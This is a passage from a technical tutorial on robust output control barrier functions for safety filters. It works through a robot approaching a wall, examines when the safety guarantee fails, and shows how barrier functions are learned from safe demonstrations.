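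Because the car has only one input, its filter remains a quadratic program. The condition $\rho + \hat q u \ge s|u|$ is equivalent to the two linear constraints $\rho + \hat q u \ge su$ and $\rho + \hat q u \ge -su$. The same holds for a controller that only steers.

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) combines MR-CBFs with a backup controller to obtain a set that the machine can stay in. Its filter uses the estimated state to predict the path under the backup controller, then imposes one conic constraint for each sampled moment along that path and one for its end. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also combines backup controllers with estimated states and adds guarantees under input limits.

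A solver can return a safe input only if one exists. A valid ROCBF $h$ guarantees one for every output in $\mathcal Y$, but large error bounds can prevent any valid ROCBF from existing. In their driving simulation, Lindemann and colleagues found that raising $\Delta_X$ above 0.5 made the learned ROCBFs infeasible. Dean and colleagues describe a common workaround that adds a slack variable to the constraint and penalizes it heavily in the objective. The program then always has a solution, and they prove that the resulting controller is locally Lipschitz if the error bound is positive for every output. But whenever the slack is positive, the input may violate the safety condition.

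## What does the robust condition require in a worked example?

A robot that moves along a line towards a wall has one state variable and one input, so a few lines of algebra give every number in the ROCBF condition. The state $x$ is the robot's distance to the wall in metres. The input $u$ is its commanded velocity in metres per second, positive when the robot backs away. The robot should stay at least 1 m from the wall, so $h(x) = x - 1$, and $C$ contains every $x \ge 1$.

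The robot's motion follows $\dot x = F + Gu$. In the model, $\hat F = 0$ and $\hat G = 1$, so the robot moves exactly as commanded. In reality, a sloping floor may make the robot creep at up to 0.1 m/s in either direction, so $\Delta_F = 0.1$. The wheels may deliver up to 10% more or less than the commanded velocity, so $\Delta_G = 0.1$. The position estimate may be wrong by up to 0.2 m in either direction, so $\Delta_X = 0.2$.

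Finally, the example uses $\alpha(r) = r$. Lindemann and colleagues used the same $\alpha$ and the same two model bounds in their driving simulation, but a larger $\Delta_X$ of 0.5. The robot's ordinary controller always drives towards the wall faster than the filter allows, so the filter always applies the lowest input that satisfies its condition.

### The lowest permitted input

The gradient of $h$ is 1 everywhere, and so is its dual norm. The function $B$, which contains the margin for model error, becomes

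$$B(x,u) = u + (x - 1) - (0.1 + 0.1|u|).$$

The position enters only through the term $x - 1$. When $x$ changes by one metre, $B$ changes by exactly 1, so $\mathrm{Lip}_B = 1$ and the margin for estimation error is $1 \times 0.2$. With $\hat x$ for the estimated position, the ROCBF condition is

$$u + (\hat x - 1) - (0.1 + 0.1|u|) - 0.2 \ge 0.$$

Suppose the estimate is 2 m. Without margins, the condition is $u + 1 \ge 0$, so the plain CBF filter allows any input down to $-1$ m/s.

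The model margin changes this to $u + 1 - 0.1 - 0.1|u| \ge 0$. For an input towards the wall, $|u| = -u$, so the left-hand side equals $1.1u + 0.9$. The lowest allowed input is $-0.9/1.1 = -0.818$ m/s.

The estimation margin subtracts another 0.2, which leaves $1.1u + 0.7 \ge 0$ and a lowest input of $-0.7/1.1 = -0.636$ m/s. At this distance, the robust filter lets the robot approach at less than two-thirds of the speed the plain filter allows.

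The same steps give the lowest input for any other estimate:

$$u_{\min}(\hat x) = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{\hat x - 1.3}{1.1} & \text{if } \hat x \ge 1.3, \\[8pt] \dfrac{1.3 - \hat x}{0.9} & \text{if } \hat x < 1.3. \end{cases}$$

The divisor changes because the harmful wheel error depends on the direction of travel. The danger is that the wheels deliver 10% too much while the robot approaches the wall, or 10% too little once it has to back away.

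### Where the robot comes to rest

Now suppose that each error makes the robot less safe. The estimate is always 0.2 m too large, the floor slopes towards the wall, so $F = -0.1$, and the wheels are weak, so $G = 0.9$. A constant offset is simple but realistic. Cosner and colleagues simulated a Segway that drove towards a line while its measured position lagged 0.4 m behind the true one.

To stand still, the robot has to cancel the creep, which requires $-0.1 + 0.9u = 0$ and hence $u = 0.111$ m/s. The plain filter applies $u = 1 - \hat x$. Since $\hat x = x + 0.2$, this equals $0.8 - x$, and the robot comes to rest where

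$$0.8 - x = 0.111, \qquad x = 0.689 \text{ m}.$$

That is 0.311 m inside the forbidden zone. A robot that starts at a true distance of 2 m crosses the 1 m mark after about 1.6 seconds, still moving at 0.28 m/s.

Near its resting point the robust filter applies $u = (1.3 - \hat x)/0.9$, which equals $(1.1 - x)/0.9$. Setting this equal to the required input gives

$$\frac{1.1 - x}{0.9} = 0.111, \qquad x = 1 \text{ m}.$$

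The robot approaches the boundary ever more slowly and never crosses it. For true distances below 1.1 m, substituting the filter's input into the equation of motion gives

$$\dot x = -0.1 + (1.1 - x) = -(x - 1).$$

The barrier inequality holds with equality here, so a smaller margin would not have been enough. If the wheels delivered 10% too much during the approach and 10% too little afterwards, the equality would hold at every distance. The Lipschitz margin is no larger than necessary in this example because the graph of $B$ against $x$ is a straight line.

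Neither margin is enough on its own. With only the model margin, the robot stops at 0.8 m, which is 0.2 m short of the requirement, exactly the error in the estimate. With only the estimation margin, which gives an MR-CBF, it stops at 0.889 m, which is 0.111 m short. The two shortfalls add up to that of the plain filter.

If no error occurs, the robot comes to rest where the filter's lowest input is zero. The plain filter stops it at exactly 1 m and the robust filter at 1.3 m, so the robust filter gives up 0.3 m of usable space. Of this, 0.1 m is for the creep and 0.2 m is for the estimate. The wheel error adds nothing because it has no effect on a robot commanded to stand still.

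The robust filter leaves more unnecessary space when the errors happen to point away from the wall. With an estimate 0.2 m too small, an outward creep of 0.1 m/s and weak wheels, it stops the robot at 1.62 m. The plain filter would have stopped it at 1.31 m, which is safe only because of the direction of the errors.

The table collects these results. Its last column gives the input each filter requires when the estimate is 0.8 m, which matters once the robot's speed is limited.

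| Filter | Lowest input at an estimate of 2 m | Rests at, worst errors | Rests at, no errors | Lowest input at an estimate of 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBF | −1 m/s | 0.689 m | 1 m | 0.2 m/s |
| Model margin only | −0.818 m/s | 0.8 m | 1.1 m | 0.333 m/s |
| Estimation margin only | −0.8 m/s | 0.889 m | 1.2 m | 0.4 m/s |
| Both margins (ROCBF) | −0.636 m/s | 1 m | 1.3 m | 0.556 m/s |

### Adding an input limit

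So far the filter could command any velocity. Suppose instead that it can command at most 0.5 m/s in either direction. The plain CBF condition still has a solution at every distance down to 0.5 m, which is well outside $C$, so $h$ remains a valid CBF.

The ROCBF condition must also have a solution for every estimate that can occur while the robot is in $C$. The estimate may be 0.2 m too small as well as too large, so it can read 0.8 m while the robot stands on the boundary at 1 m. The condition then demands

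$$u \ge \frac{1.3 - 0.8}{0.9} = 0.556 \text{ m/s},$$

which the robot cannot deliver. With $\alpha(r) = r$, therefore, $h$ satisfies the CBF condition but not the ROCBF condition. Either margin alone would have been affordable, since the table shows demands of 0.333 and 0.4 m/s. Only the two together exceed the limit.

To find out how accurate the estimate has to be, keep $\Delta_X$ as an unknown. The lowest reading at the boundary is $1 - \Delta_X$, and the condition at full speed away from the wall becomes

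$$0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 + (1 - \Delta_X - 1) - \Delta_X \ge 0 .$$

The first two terms equal 0.35, so the condition reduces to $2\Delta_X \le 0.35$, or $\Delta_X \le 0.175$ m. The error must be strictly less than 0.175 m, though, because the definition requires a solution on an open set of outputs. That set includes some outputs from positions slightly beyond the boundary, where the estimate could be lower still.

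### Why the error counts twice

$\Delta_X$ appears twice in the last inequality, for different reasons. The first copy is there because the estimate can lie below the true position, so a robot at 1 m may seem to be at 0.8 m. The second is the filter's own margin, which it needs because its input has to work for every position consistent with the reading. For a reading of 0.8 m, those positions range from 0.6 to 1 m from the wall.

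At 0.6 m the robot would already be 0.4 m too close, and the barrier inequality would require it to retreat at 0.4 m/s or more. With the worst creep and weak wheels, this requires $-0.1 + 0.9u \ge 0.4$, which again gives $u \ge 0.556$. This requirement is calculated for a position 0.4 m from the true one, which is twice the largest possible estimation error.

The tolerable-error theorem of Dean and colleagues contains the same factor for the same reason. In this example, moving away from the wall at full speed satisfies the robust condition at the boundary with a margin of 0.35, and the Lipschitz constant is 1, so the tolerable error is $0.35/2 = 0.175$. Without an input limit, any estimation error would be tolerable under the theorem, because the input has the same effect on $h$ at every position.

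A robot that started in $C$ and has stayed there cannot be at 0.6 m, but the condition does not use this history. At the true position of 1 m, an input of 0.111 m/s would be enough to hold the robot against the worst errors, and full speed would move it away from the wall at 0.35 m/s or more. So the robot is not in danger when the condition fails, even though the filter has no available input that satisfies the theorem.

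A gentler $\alpha$ is one way out, and the definition of an ROCBF leaves this choice to the designer. With $\alpha(r) = 0.5r$, the Lipschitz constant of $B$ falls to 0.5, and the demand at a reading of 0.8 m drops to

$$u \ge \frac{0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4}{0.9} = 0.333 \text{ m/s}.$$

The function $h$ is then an ROCBF even with the 0.5 m/s limit, and the tolerable error doubles to 0.35 m. But the robot stops at 1.4 m when no error occurs, and at an estimated 2 m it may approach at only 0.27 m/s. Changing $\alpha$ does not always help. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* points out that some systems have a CBF but no MR-CBF.

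Setting $\Delta_X$ below the true error bound can make the robot violate the safety constraint. Suppose the designer returns to $\alpha(r) = r$ and sets $\Delta_X$ to 0.15 m, although the estimate can still be 0.2 m too large. Under the worst errors, the robot then comes to rest at 0.95 m, which violates the constraint by the 5 cm missing from the bound.

### Motion for all time

The last step of the safety proof is to show that trajectories continue for all time. The ROCBF theorem guarantees this when $C$ is compact, but here $C$ extends from 1 m to infinity, so the proof has to use the equation of motion instead.

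Consider the filter without the speed limit. Inside $C$, the size of its input is never more than $x$. If the estimate is below 1.3 m, the input is at most 0.556 m/s, and $x$ is at least 1. If the estimate is higher, the input has size $(\hat x - 1.3)/1.1$, which is at most $(x - 1.1)/1.1$ and therefore less than $x$. Together with the bounds on $F$ and $G$, this gives

$$|\dot x| \le 0.1 + 1.1x \le 1.2x ,$$

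where the last step uses $x \ge 1$. The speed grows at most linearly with distance, and so

$$x(t) \le x(0)\,e^{1.2t}.$$

If the robot starts at 2 m, the bound after ten seconds is about 325 km. This is very loose for a robot driving towards a wall, but the bound is finite then and at every later time. The trajectory therefore cannot end, and $C$ is robustly output controlled forward invariant even though it is unbounded.

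The barrier condition alone does not ensure that the robot's trajectory continues for all time. An ordinary controller could command $u = \hat x^2$, which points away from the wall. The robust filter would pass this input unchanged, because it satisfies the condition at every estimate of 0.8 m or more. With an exact model and an exact estimate, the robot would follow $\dot x = x^2$, the earlier example of a trajectory that ends after a finite time. Limiting the commanded speed prevents this.

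## Which assumptions does the guarantee rest on, and what happens when one fails?

If no safe input exists, the solver stops, so the operator can notice the failure. When most other assumptions fail, the filter keeps running with no sign of a fault. The robot with too small a $\Delta_X$, for example, came to rest 5 cm inside the forbidden zone, although its filter found a solution at every step and reported no fault.

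### Error bounds that hold wherever the machine can go

The proof assumes that the error bounds $\Delta_F$, $\Delta_G$ and $\Delta_X$ hold at every instant. If an error exceeds its bound while the state is near the boundary of $C$, $h$ can become negative.

The bounds only need to hold in $C$ and slightly beyond it, because the state stays in $C$ as long as they hold there. If someone pushes the machine outside the region where the bounds hold, the guarantee no longer applies.

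In the driving simulation by Lindemann and colleagues, a neural network estimated the car's sideways distance from its path. They plotted the network's errors on training data for distances of up to 2 m on either side, beyond which the errors were larger, and chose $\Delta_X = 0.5$ from the plot. This value is a reasonable estimate but not a proven bound, because networks usually make larger errors on images they weren't trained on. The two model bounds came from simulations and have a similar weakness.

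Dean and colleagues point out that machine-learning theory mostly studies the average error, whereas safety needs a bound on the error at each state. A camera system with an average error of 0.1 m may be exact in 99 images out of 100 and off by 10 m in the other. They simulated a Segway with a learned camera model and assumed an error bound of 0.2, but the error reached 0.201 during the run with the robust filter. The Segway stayed in the safe set, but the theorem did not strictly apply to that run.

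A Kalman filter gives a standard deviation along with its estimate. If the noise follows a normal distribution, no finite bound on the error is certain to hold. The error in one variable stays within three standard deviations 99.7% of the time, so at ten updates a second it exceeds them about once every 37 seconds on average.

Conformal prediction turns recorded errors into a bound without assuming any particular distribution. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, apply it to whole runs of a machine. They need $M$ calibration runs in which the true state is available, and they note the largest estimation error in each. They sort these $M$ numbers and take the one at position

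$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\beta) \rceil ,$$

where $\beta$ is the accepted probability of failure and the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 runs and $\beta = 0.05$, this is the 95th smallest. If the next run is statistically like the others, its largest error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible positions among them. It is therefore at or below the chosen number with a probability of at least 95%. With fewer than 19 runs, the position would lie past the end of the list, and the method would give no finite bound at this level.

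The recorded errors cover only the moments at which the runs were sampled. If the error grows at a rate of at most $L$ times its size plus a constant $w$, a bound $r$ at one sample becomes

$$r\,e^{LT} + \frac{w}{L}\left(e^{LT} - 1\right)$$

just before the next one, a time $T$ later. For $r = 0.5$, $L = 1$ per second, $w = 0.2$ per second and $T = 0.1$ s, it grows to 0.57.

The resulting guarantee is weaker than the ROCBF theorem. It covers a run of fixed length, whereas the theorem covers all later time. If each one-minute run has a 5% chance of exceeding the bound and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 60 runs exceeds it is about 95%. Exceeding the bound does not necessarily cause a collision, but the proof no longer rules one out.

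The 95% is also an average over all kinds of runs, as Jahanshahi and Chen stress. If a tenth of the runs are in fog, the bound could hold in every clear run but only half of the foggy ones. Finally, the calibration runs must come from the same closed loop as later operation. A new bound changes the filter's margin and hence the machine's motion, so strictly speaking it requires new calibration runs. For differences between simulation and reality, the survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends robust conformal prediction, which allows for a limited shift between the two distributions.

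### A safe input for every output

The control law must choose an input from the set $U_s(y,t)$, which is impossible where that set is empty. In the cone program, an input $u$ is safe if $\rho + \langle \hat q, u\rangle \ge s\|u\|$, where $\hat q = \hat G^\top \nabla h$ and $s$ is the part of the robustness margin that grows with the size of the input.

An input of size $r$ does most good when it points along $\hat q$. It then adds $r\|\hat q\|$ to the left-hand side and $rs$ to the right-hand side, so it helps only if

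$$\|\hat G^\top \nabla h\| \ >\ s = \|\nabla h\|\Delta_G + (L_2 + L_3)\Delta_X .$$

Otherwise zero is the best input, and the condition has a solution only if $\rho \ge 0$. If the input helps but its size cannot exceed $u_{\max}$, a solution exists exactly when

$$\rho + u_{\max}\left(\|\hat q\| - s\right) \ge 0 .$$

The car model of Lindemann and colleagues illustrates the first inequality. Steering changes the car's heading at a rate proportional to $v/2.51$, where 2.51 m is the distance between the axles, and $\Delta_G$ is 0.1. Even if $h$ depended only on the heading and the state were known exactly, steering would help only above 0.25 m/s. All the runs started from a standstill, where steering has no modelled effect, so the condition must hold there without steering. At the car's target speed of 20 km/h, $v/2.51$ is about 2.2 and this problem does not arise.

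Barrier conditions that can each be satisfied alone may be impossible to satisfy together. For example, if the robot that must stay 1 m from a wall is in a corridor 2.5 m wide, and the same rule applies to both walls, two ordinary filters leave it a strip 0.5 m wide. With the robust margins, each filter makes the robot back away from its wall whenever the estimated distance is below 1.3 m. In the middle of the corridor both distances are 1.25 m, so the two conditions require motion in opposite directions.

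When no solution exists, the filter's output is undefined. This may cause deadlock or unsafe, unstable or discontinuous behaviour (Mestres and Cortes, 2023, *Feasibility and Regularity Analysis of Safe Stabilizing Controllers under Uncertainty*). Many programs then repeat the last command or make an emergency stop, but the theorem does not cover either response.

Mestres and Cortes also derive how much model error a design can tolerate when the state is known. Suppose that inputs of size at most $b$ can meet the barrier inequality on the true machine with at least $\eta$ to spare. When $h$ is known exactly, the robust condition has a solution if

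$$\|\nabla h\|\,(\Delta_F + \Delta_G\, b) < \frac{\eta}{2} .$$

The model error counts twice because the model may understate the input's effect, and the filter then subtracts a margin in case the model overstates it. If braking leaves 2 m/s to spare in $\dot h$, the combined model error must therefore change $\dot h$ by less than 1 m/s.

Rober and colleagues note that a measurement-robust CBF becomes harder to find as the estimation error grows. To keep more of the input's effect, their drift-measurement-robust CBF takes the worst case over the possible states only for the terms without $u$, and evaluates the input's effect at the estimate. This constraint alone does not prove safety, because the input may have a different effect at the true state. After choosing an input, the filter can therefore compute the largest drop in its effect from the estimate to any possible state. If the constraint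 holds with at least that much margin, the input satisfies the barrier inequality at the true state.

Other designs make sure in advance that a solution exists. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026), the input enters every constraint only as its difference from the backup controller's command, so that command satisfies all the constraints and the filter always has a solution in its operating set. For linear systems with separate limits on each input, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) gives a certificate that the filter will have a solution for all time. Both filters use the state itself, so using an estimate would still require an additional margin.

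### Slack variables

A slack variable $\delta$ always restores a solution by letting the filter violate the barrier inequality at a price. For the ordinary linear constraint, the filter minimizes $\tfrac12\|u-k\|^2 + P\delta^2$, where $P$ is the weight of the penalty. If the proposed input $k$ falls short of the inequality by $|\sigma|$, the optimal slack is

$$\delta = \frac{|\sigma|}{1 + 2P\|q\|^2} .$$

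The slack is positive whenever the filter intervenes, even if a fully safe input exists. For the car 60 m from the wall, with a driver who wants to accelerate, the shortfall was 14 and $q = -4$, so a weight of 100 gives a slack of 0.0044 m/s. If the slack never exceeds this value and $\gamma = 0.5$, the margin can fall to about −9 mm. Where the input has no effect on the margin, $q = 0$ and the slack equals the shortfall.

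If the penalty is proportional to $\delta$ and its weight is large enough, here anything above 0.875, the slack is exactly zero whenever the strict problem has a solution. When the strict problem has no solution, the slack must be nonzero whatever the penalty. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) warns that slack variables may compromise safety for this reason. They are still useful as an alarm, because recording $\delta$ shows when the guarantee lapsed and by how much.

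### A control law without jumps

The theorem assumes that the control law is continuous in the output and piecewise continuous in time. Without continuity, the equation of motion may have no solution in the ordinary sense, and the proof would then have no trajectory to apply to. The ROCBF condition guarantees a safe input for each output, but it does not guarantee continuity, because similar outputs might receive very different inputs.

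In practice the failure appears as chattering or as extreme commands. Suppose the car must stop 1 m from the wall, so that $h = p - 1 - v^2/10$, but it is already outside $C$ with $h = -0.5$. For $\gamma = 0.5$, the barrier inequality requires

$$u \le -5 - \frac{1.25}{v} .$$

The required braking is 6.25 m/s² at 1 m/s and 17.5 m/s² at 0.1 m/s. It grows without limit as the car slows, because braking has less and less effect on the margin.

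Xu and colleagues proved in 2015 that a quadratic-program filter with one barrier and no input limits is locally Lipschitz wherever the input affects the margin. For several constraints, *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* proves that the filter is locally Lipschitz if the gradients of the active constraints with respect to $u$ are linearly independent. Two barriers that push the input in exactly opposite directions violate this condition.

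Smooth functions do not guarantee a locally Lipschitz solution. Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023), in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers*, discuss an example by Robinson in which the objective is smooth and strongly convex, the constraints are smooth and the feasible set has a non-empty interior, yet the solution is not locally Lipschitz. Continuity is easier to obtain. *Exponential Stability of Parametric Optimization-Based Controllers via Lur'e Contractivity* (2024) states a general result that the solution is continuous if the functions are twice continuously differentiable, the objective is strongly convex, the constraints are convex and some input satisfies them strictly.

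This result does not apply directly to the cone program of an ROCBF, because $\|u\|$ is not differentiable at zero. Dean and colleagues left Lipschitz continuity open for their cone program without slack. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* proves Lipschitz continuity for robust CBFs with a single input and leaves the general case to future work.

Mestres and Cortes prove that, for feasible cone constraints of this type and any number of inputs, a smooth safe controller exists and the smallest safe input is point-Lipschitz. This means that near any given state, the input changes at most in proportion to the distance from that state. The property is weaker than local Lipschitz continuity, but it implies continuity, which is enough for the ROCBF theorem. Their results do not cover input limits.

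The estimate must not jump either, since the filter's input depends on $\hat X(y)$. Lindemann and colleagues assume both $\hat X$ and $\Delta_X$ are locally Lipschitz. A detector that starts reporting an obstacle when its confidence passes a threshold violates this assumption.

*Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (2025) modifies the barrier construction to guarantee a Lipschitz control law. For linear systems, the explicit filter with separate input limits also has this property. Continuity is sufficient but not necessary, since some discontinuous controllers also keep a set invariant. Mestres and colleagues give the example of a controller that removes any motion out of a convex set. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that engineers have used safety filters with great success even without a proof of Lipschitz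 continuity.

### Sampled and delayed control

The theorem describes a controller that reacts to every output instantly, but a computer reads the sensors every $T$ seconds and holds the input constant in between. Satisfying the barrier inequality only at the sampling times is not enough for the guarantee to hold.

Suppose a robot has exact velocity control and is $x$ metres from a wall, with $h = x - 1$ and $\alpha(r) = \gamma r$. If the filter applies the lowest permitted velocity and holds it for an interval $T$, the margin $h$ is multiplied by $1 - \gamma T$ in each interval. When $\gamma T > 1$, this factor is negative, so the robot crosses the boundary. With $\gamma = 10$ per second and $T = 0.2$ s, a robot 2 m from the wall would drive towards it at 10 m/s for 0.2 seconds and reach it. With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the same robot would never cross the boundary.

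Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, derive a margin for disturbances, measurement errors and sampling together. Let $\bar v$ be the greatest speed $\|\dot x\|$ at which the true state can change. During one interval, the state moves at most $T\bar v$ from where it was at the sample, so it stays within $\Delta_X + T\bar v$ of the estimate. Applied to an ROCBF whose model does not depend on time, this gives the condition

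$$B(\hat x_k, u_k) - \mathrm{Lip}_B\,(\Delta_X + T\bar v) \ \ge\ 0 ,$$

where $\hat x_k$ is the estimate at the latest sample, $u_k$ is the input held until the next, and $\mathrm{Lip}_B$ covers all states within the larger distance. If a command takes effect only after a delay $\tau$, it remains in force until $T + \tau$ after the measurement. The same argument then applies with $T + \tau$ in place of $T$.

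For the robot with a 0.5 m/s limit, an uncertain floor and uncertain wheels, $\bar v = 0.1 + 1.1 \times 0.5 = 0.65$ m/s. The table uses $\alpha(r) = r$ and shows how timing reduces the available space and the tolerance for estimation errors. The resting distances assume $\Delta_X = 0.2$ m and no actual errors.

| Timing | Added to $\Delta_X$ | Resting distance | Upper limit on $\Delta_X$ for a solution to exist throughout $C$ |
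|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous control | 0 | 1.3 m | 0.175 m |
| Sampling every 0.1 s | 0.065 m | 1.365 m | 0.143 m |
| The same, with a further 0.1 s delay | 0.13 m | 1.43 m | 0.11 m |

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, prove that the linear term $T\bar v$ is always smaller than an earlier bound, $\bar v(e^{LT}-1)/L$, where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant. For $L = 3$ per second, the older bound is 17% larger at $T = 0.1$ s and more than six times as large at $T = 1$ s. Another of their conditions uses the second time derivative of $h$ and needs at most half the linear margin. In simulations of a wheeled robot and a turning spacecraft, the new conditions let the machines complete tasks that the older condition prevented. These results assume an exact model and exactly measured states.

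*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) constrains the value of $h$ at the next sample instead of its rate of change, and adds a margin proportional to $T$ for the time between samples. The method does not require knowing the relative degree. For systems with delays, *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) recomputes the invariant set for a backup controller that can change its command only at the sampling times.

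Omitting the margin may cause only a small violation. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves, under some regularity conditions, that a slightly expanded safe set stays invariant if the sampling error is small enough. A fast control loop may therefore overshoot the boundary only slightly, and a designer can allow for this by moving the boundary inward.

### A start inside the safe set

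The proof compares $h$ with a curve that starts at $h(x(0))$, so it needs $h(x(0)) \ge 0$. The controller knows only the estimate, and a non-negative $h(\hat x)$ does not settle the matter. If $\mathrm{Lip}_h$ is the Lipschitz constant of $h$ on $\mathcal X(y)$, then

$$h(x) \ \ge\ h(\hat x) - \mathrm{Lip}_h\,\|\hat x - x\| \ \ge\ h(\hat x) - \mathrm{Lip}_h\,\Delta_X(y) .$$

The true state therefore lies in $C$ whenever

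$$h(\hat x) \ \ge\ \mathrm{Lip}_h\,\Delta_X(y) .$$

For the car with $h = p - v^2/10$, an estimated speed of 20 m/s and $\Delta_X = 0.5$, the constant is about 4.2, so the estimated margin must be at least 2.1 m. An estimated $p$ of 41 m gives a margin of 1 m and fails the check, while 43 m gives a margin of 3 m and passes.

A state that fails the check may still lie in $C$. A sharper test computes the smallest value of $h$ over all states in $\mathcal X(y)$, as Jahanshahi and Chen do with their own safety function. For obstacle avoidance, this means enlarging each obstacle by the possible error.

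Under the theorem's assumptions, one successful check at the start is enough, but any event outside the model, such as a restart or a collision with another vehicle, requires a new check. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses the same inequality throughout operation, subtracting the product of the Lipschitz constant and a conformal error bound from $h(\hat x)$ and requiring the result to satisfy a barrier condition.

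The ROCBF theorem gives no guarantee if the machine starts outside $C$. The barrier inequality can bring the state back to $C$, but only where the inequality also holds outside $C$, and the open set $\mathcal Y$ may extend only slightly beyond the outputs from $C$. The simplest remedy is to start the machine at rest and far from any obstacle.

### A specification that includes the real hazards

The invariance theorem does not involve the geometric safe set $S$, so the designer must separately ensure that $C$ lies inside $S$. For a learned $h$, this containment depends on conditions on the training data.

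$S$ must also account for the actual hazards. If $h$ measures the distance from the centre of a car to a wall, the specification must include the distance from the centre to the bumper. In the driving simulation of Lindemann and colleagues, the state consists only of the car's speed, an internal variable of the speed controller, the distance from the path and the heading error, so it does not represent a pedestrian on the path. A car could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still hit a pedestrian, and a smaller $\Delta_X$ would not help. The remedy is to add the pedestrian's position and an error bound for it to the model.

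Invariance also does not imply progress. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that a filter can create undesired resting points, endless cycles and trajectories that run off to infinity. For example, suppose a robot in the plane controls its velocity and heads straight for a target at the origin, with $k(x) = -x$. A round pillar of radius 1 m has its centre at $(3, 0)$. If the robot starts at $(5, 0)$, the filter slows it down and it comes to rest against the pillar at $(4, 0)$, where the proposed velocity points straight into the pillar and the filter removes all of it. A small sideways displacement would let the robot slide around the pillar, but the barrier condition does not provide one.

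## How can a robust output control barrier function be learned from safe demonstrations?

The car's barrier function came from a formula for its stopping distance, but few machines have such a formula. Even for the car, the natural correction for weaker brakes, $p - v^2/8$, narrowly failed the robust test. A designer needs a twice differentiable $h$ whose safe set $C$ lies inside the geometric safe set $S$ and is large enough to be useful. There must also be a safe input for every output that can occur. This requirement depends on the models, the estimator, all three error bounds, $h$ and its gradient, so a change to $h$ that satisfies it in one state can easily violate it in another.

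For systems with polynomial equations, engineers often use sum-of-squares programming. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the identity $x^2 - 2x + 2 = (x-1)^2 + 1$ proves that the left-hand side is positive everywhere. A computer can search for such identities with semidefinite programming, which is convex optimization over matrices. The matrix in this search has one row for each product of state variables up to half the polynomial's degree. A degree-6 polynomial needs 10 rows with two state variables, 35 with four and 455 with twelve, and the 455-row matrix has over 100,000 independent entries.

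When the control input must also be chosen, the unknown coefficients of $h$ multiply those of the controller, so the problem is no longer convex. Programs usually alternate between fixing one set of coefficients and solving for the other, but they are not guaranteed to find the best solution. The method also does not directly handle the sine of a heading angle or the norms in the ROCBF condition. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that a system may be safe even if no certificate is found for it.

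Lindemann and colleagues fit $h$ to recordings of safe behaviour and give conditions under which the fitted function is a valid ROCBF. Their method extends that of Robey and colleagues, who assumed that the state and the dynamics are known exactly.

### The demonstrations and the layer around them

Each demonstration is a triple $(y_i, t_i, u_i)$ of a sensor output, a time and the input the expert chose. The expert may be a person or a controller with better information than the final machine will have. The estimator turns each output into an estimated state $\hat x_i = \hat X(y_i)$.

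The region $D$ consists of all points within $\varepsilon$ of some estimated state $\hat x_i$, excluding the outer boundary. The estimated states therefore form an $\varepsilon$-net of $D$, which is a finite set with a member within $\varepsilon$ of every point of $D$. $D$ must lie inside $S$. If it doesn't, the designer reduces $\varepsilon$ or drops the recordings closest to the edge of $S$.

Around $D$ lies a layer $N$ of fixed width, and the method labels all of it unsafe. The states in $N$ need not be dangerous, but no expert has shown how to stay safe there. A computer fills the layer with sample points $z_j$ that form an $\varepsilon_N$-net of it. These points need no inputs, because $h$ only has to be negative there. A thin layer is enough, since a continuous trajectory cannot leave $D$ without passing through it. The learned safe set is

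$$C = \{x \in D \cup N : h(x) \ge 0\}.$$

In the earlier example, a robot must stay at least 1 m from a wall. An expert drives it back and forth between 2 m and 4 m from the wall, and its position is recorded every 0.1 m. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ m, $D$ runs from 1.95 to 4.05 m. The layer covers a strip on each side of $D$, so the robot may not go beyond 4.05 m, even though that would take it farther from the wall. More recordings would enlarge $D$, but the method never extends the safe set beyond the demonstrated region.

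### Three constraints and a buffer

Write $Q$ for the left-hand side of the ROCBF condition:

$$Q(y,t,u) = B(\hat X(y),t,u) - \overline{\mathrm{Lip}}_B(y,t,u)\,\Delta_X(y) .$$

Here $\overline{\mathrm{Lip}}_B$ is the designer's upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of $B$. The learning problem is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_h\ \ & \|h\| \\
\text{subject to}\ \ & h(\hat x_i) \ge \gamma_{\text{safe}} && \text{for demonstrated states outside a buffer,}\\
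& h(z_j) \le -\gamma_{\text{unsafe}} && \text{for all sample points in the layer,}\\
& Q(y_i,t_i,u_i) \ge \gamma_{\text{dyn}} && \text{for all demonstrations.}
\end{aligned}
$$

The designer chooses the three positive margins. Minimizing the norm favours functions that vary slowly, which makes the later conditions easier to meet. The constraint on $Q$ uses the expert's input because an ROCBF only needs at least one safe input for each output, and the demonstration supplies one.

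The buffer excludes demonstrated states near the layer from the constraint $h \ge \gamma_{\text{safe}}$. Lindemann and colleagues introduce it because the constraints may otherwise conflict. In fact, without the buffer, the conditions for extending the two constraints on $h$ from sample points to whole regions could never both hold. A point on the edge of $D$ belongs to the layer, so $h$ would have to be negative there. But the same point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a demonstrated state, so $h$ would also have to be at least zero.

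To avoid this, the designer picks a target Lipschitz constant $L_h < \gamma_{\text{unsafe}}/\varepsilon_N$ and keeps only the demonstrated states whose distance from every layer point is at least

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{safe}} + \gamma_{\text{unsafe}}}{L_h} .$$

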